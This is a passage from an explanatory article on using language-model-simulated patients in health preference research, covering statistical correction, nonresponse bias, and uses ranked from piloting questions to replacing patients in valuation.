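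Using a weight of 1 when the correlation is low can make the estimate less precise. If real and simulated answers vary equally and the correlation is 0.2, the variance is 1.6 times what it would be without the simulation, so the 50 patients give only as much precision as about 31 would on their own. If every simulated patient has the same label and no other details, their answers differ only by chance. The correlation is then zero and so is the best weight, which means using the real patients' average alone.

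The 50 people must belong to the group whose values the researcher wants. If they are instead members of the public imagining the condition, and they answer 0.10 lower than their simulated counterparts, the corrected estimate is 0.35. The formula has worked properly, but it has estimated the public's average, so the result is further from the patients' 0.60 than the uncorrected estimate was. Similarly, blind people can't correct a simulation of people with chronic pain, and recently diagnosed patients may not be able to correct one of people who have been ill for decades.

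The corrected estimate also depends on who replies. If the patients who feel worst are too unwell to take part, the real answers will be too high on average, and so will the corrected estimate. When Tigre and Souto simulated nonresponse that depended on the missing answers themselves, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so at most 0.2 percent of the time. Their method can correct for differences between people who reply and people who don't if those differences are in characteristics recorded for everyone invited, such as age, but not if they appear only in the missing answers.

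The correction requires real patients anyway, so *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* reasonably asks why a researcher wouldn't put the effort into collecting more human data. The correction makes most sense when patients are hard to recruit and earlier tests have found a high correlation between simulated and real answers to similar questions.

### Uses in order of risk

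How risky a simulation is depends largely on whether its mistakes will meet a real patient before anyone acts on them.

Piloting questions is the safest use, because real participants will answer the final version and can still expose its faults. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026), 21 researchers rehearsed interviews with simulated participants. The answers were rather typical, but they helped the researchers find gaps in their plans and think of follow-up questions. Nine of the 21 worried that the simulations made interviewing too easy or too unlike real conversation. One, who studies Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, found the simulated participants' language too advanced to give any practice in rephrasing questions. A successful rehearsal is therefore weak evidence that real participants will understand the questions.

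Using simulated respondents to find omissions is slightly riskier. A team could ask simulated patients what a questionnaire about life with epilepsy leaves out. A bad suggestion takes only a few minutes to check, since the team can ask real patients whether it matters. But the team might treat the list of suggestions as complete, when it may lack the things patients seldom write about.

A model can also analyse real patients' testimony without standing in for anyone. In *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models*, Grover, Krebs and colleagues (2026) gave an open model the transcripts of five focus groups in which 28 Canadians with a history of cancer discussed sharing their health data for research. They used three sets of instructions to have the model identify themes, then compared its themes with those human analysts had published.

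The overlap was between 0.46 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means every sentence has a match in the other set. The least successful instructions also produced findings absent from the human analysis. One set of themes included a debate about compensation, partly concerning the fee for attending the focus group. The human analysts showed their themes to participants before finalizing them. A team using a model could do the same and check each theme against the transcript. The model could still miss an unusual remark, and nobody would notice unless someone also read the transcripts.

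Filling gaps in a dataset is riskier because there is no real answer to check the simulated one against. If a patient skipped one question out of fifty, researchers can base the simulation on the other 49 answers and estimate its accuracy by hiding answers they do have. But patients may skip a question because their answer is unusual or painful, so accuracy on the hidden answers may overstate accuracy on the missing ones. If a whole group is missing, researchers cannot test the simulation on that group at all, and the completed dataset will look as though the group took part.

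Replacing patients in valuation is the riskiest use. The output is a single number that can influence which treatments a health service funds, and no patient sees it first. An error in either direction harms someone, and nobody can tell from the number which way it is wrong. Grounding the simulation in testimony helps less here than elsewhere, since few people have ever said how many years of life they would trade for better health, and a label helps even less. Even an accurate number would not settle who has standing to provide the values. A health service that wants patients' values could use a simulation to prepare the interviews, but it should get the values from patients.
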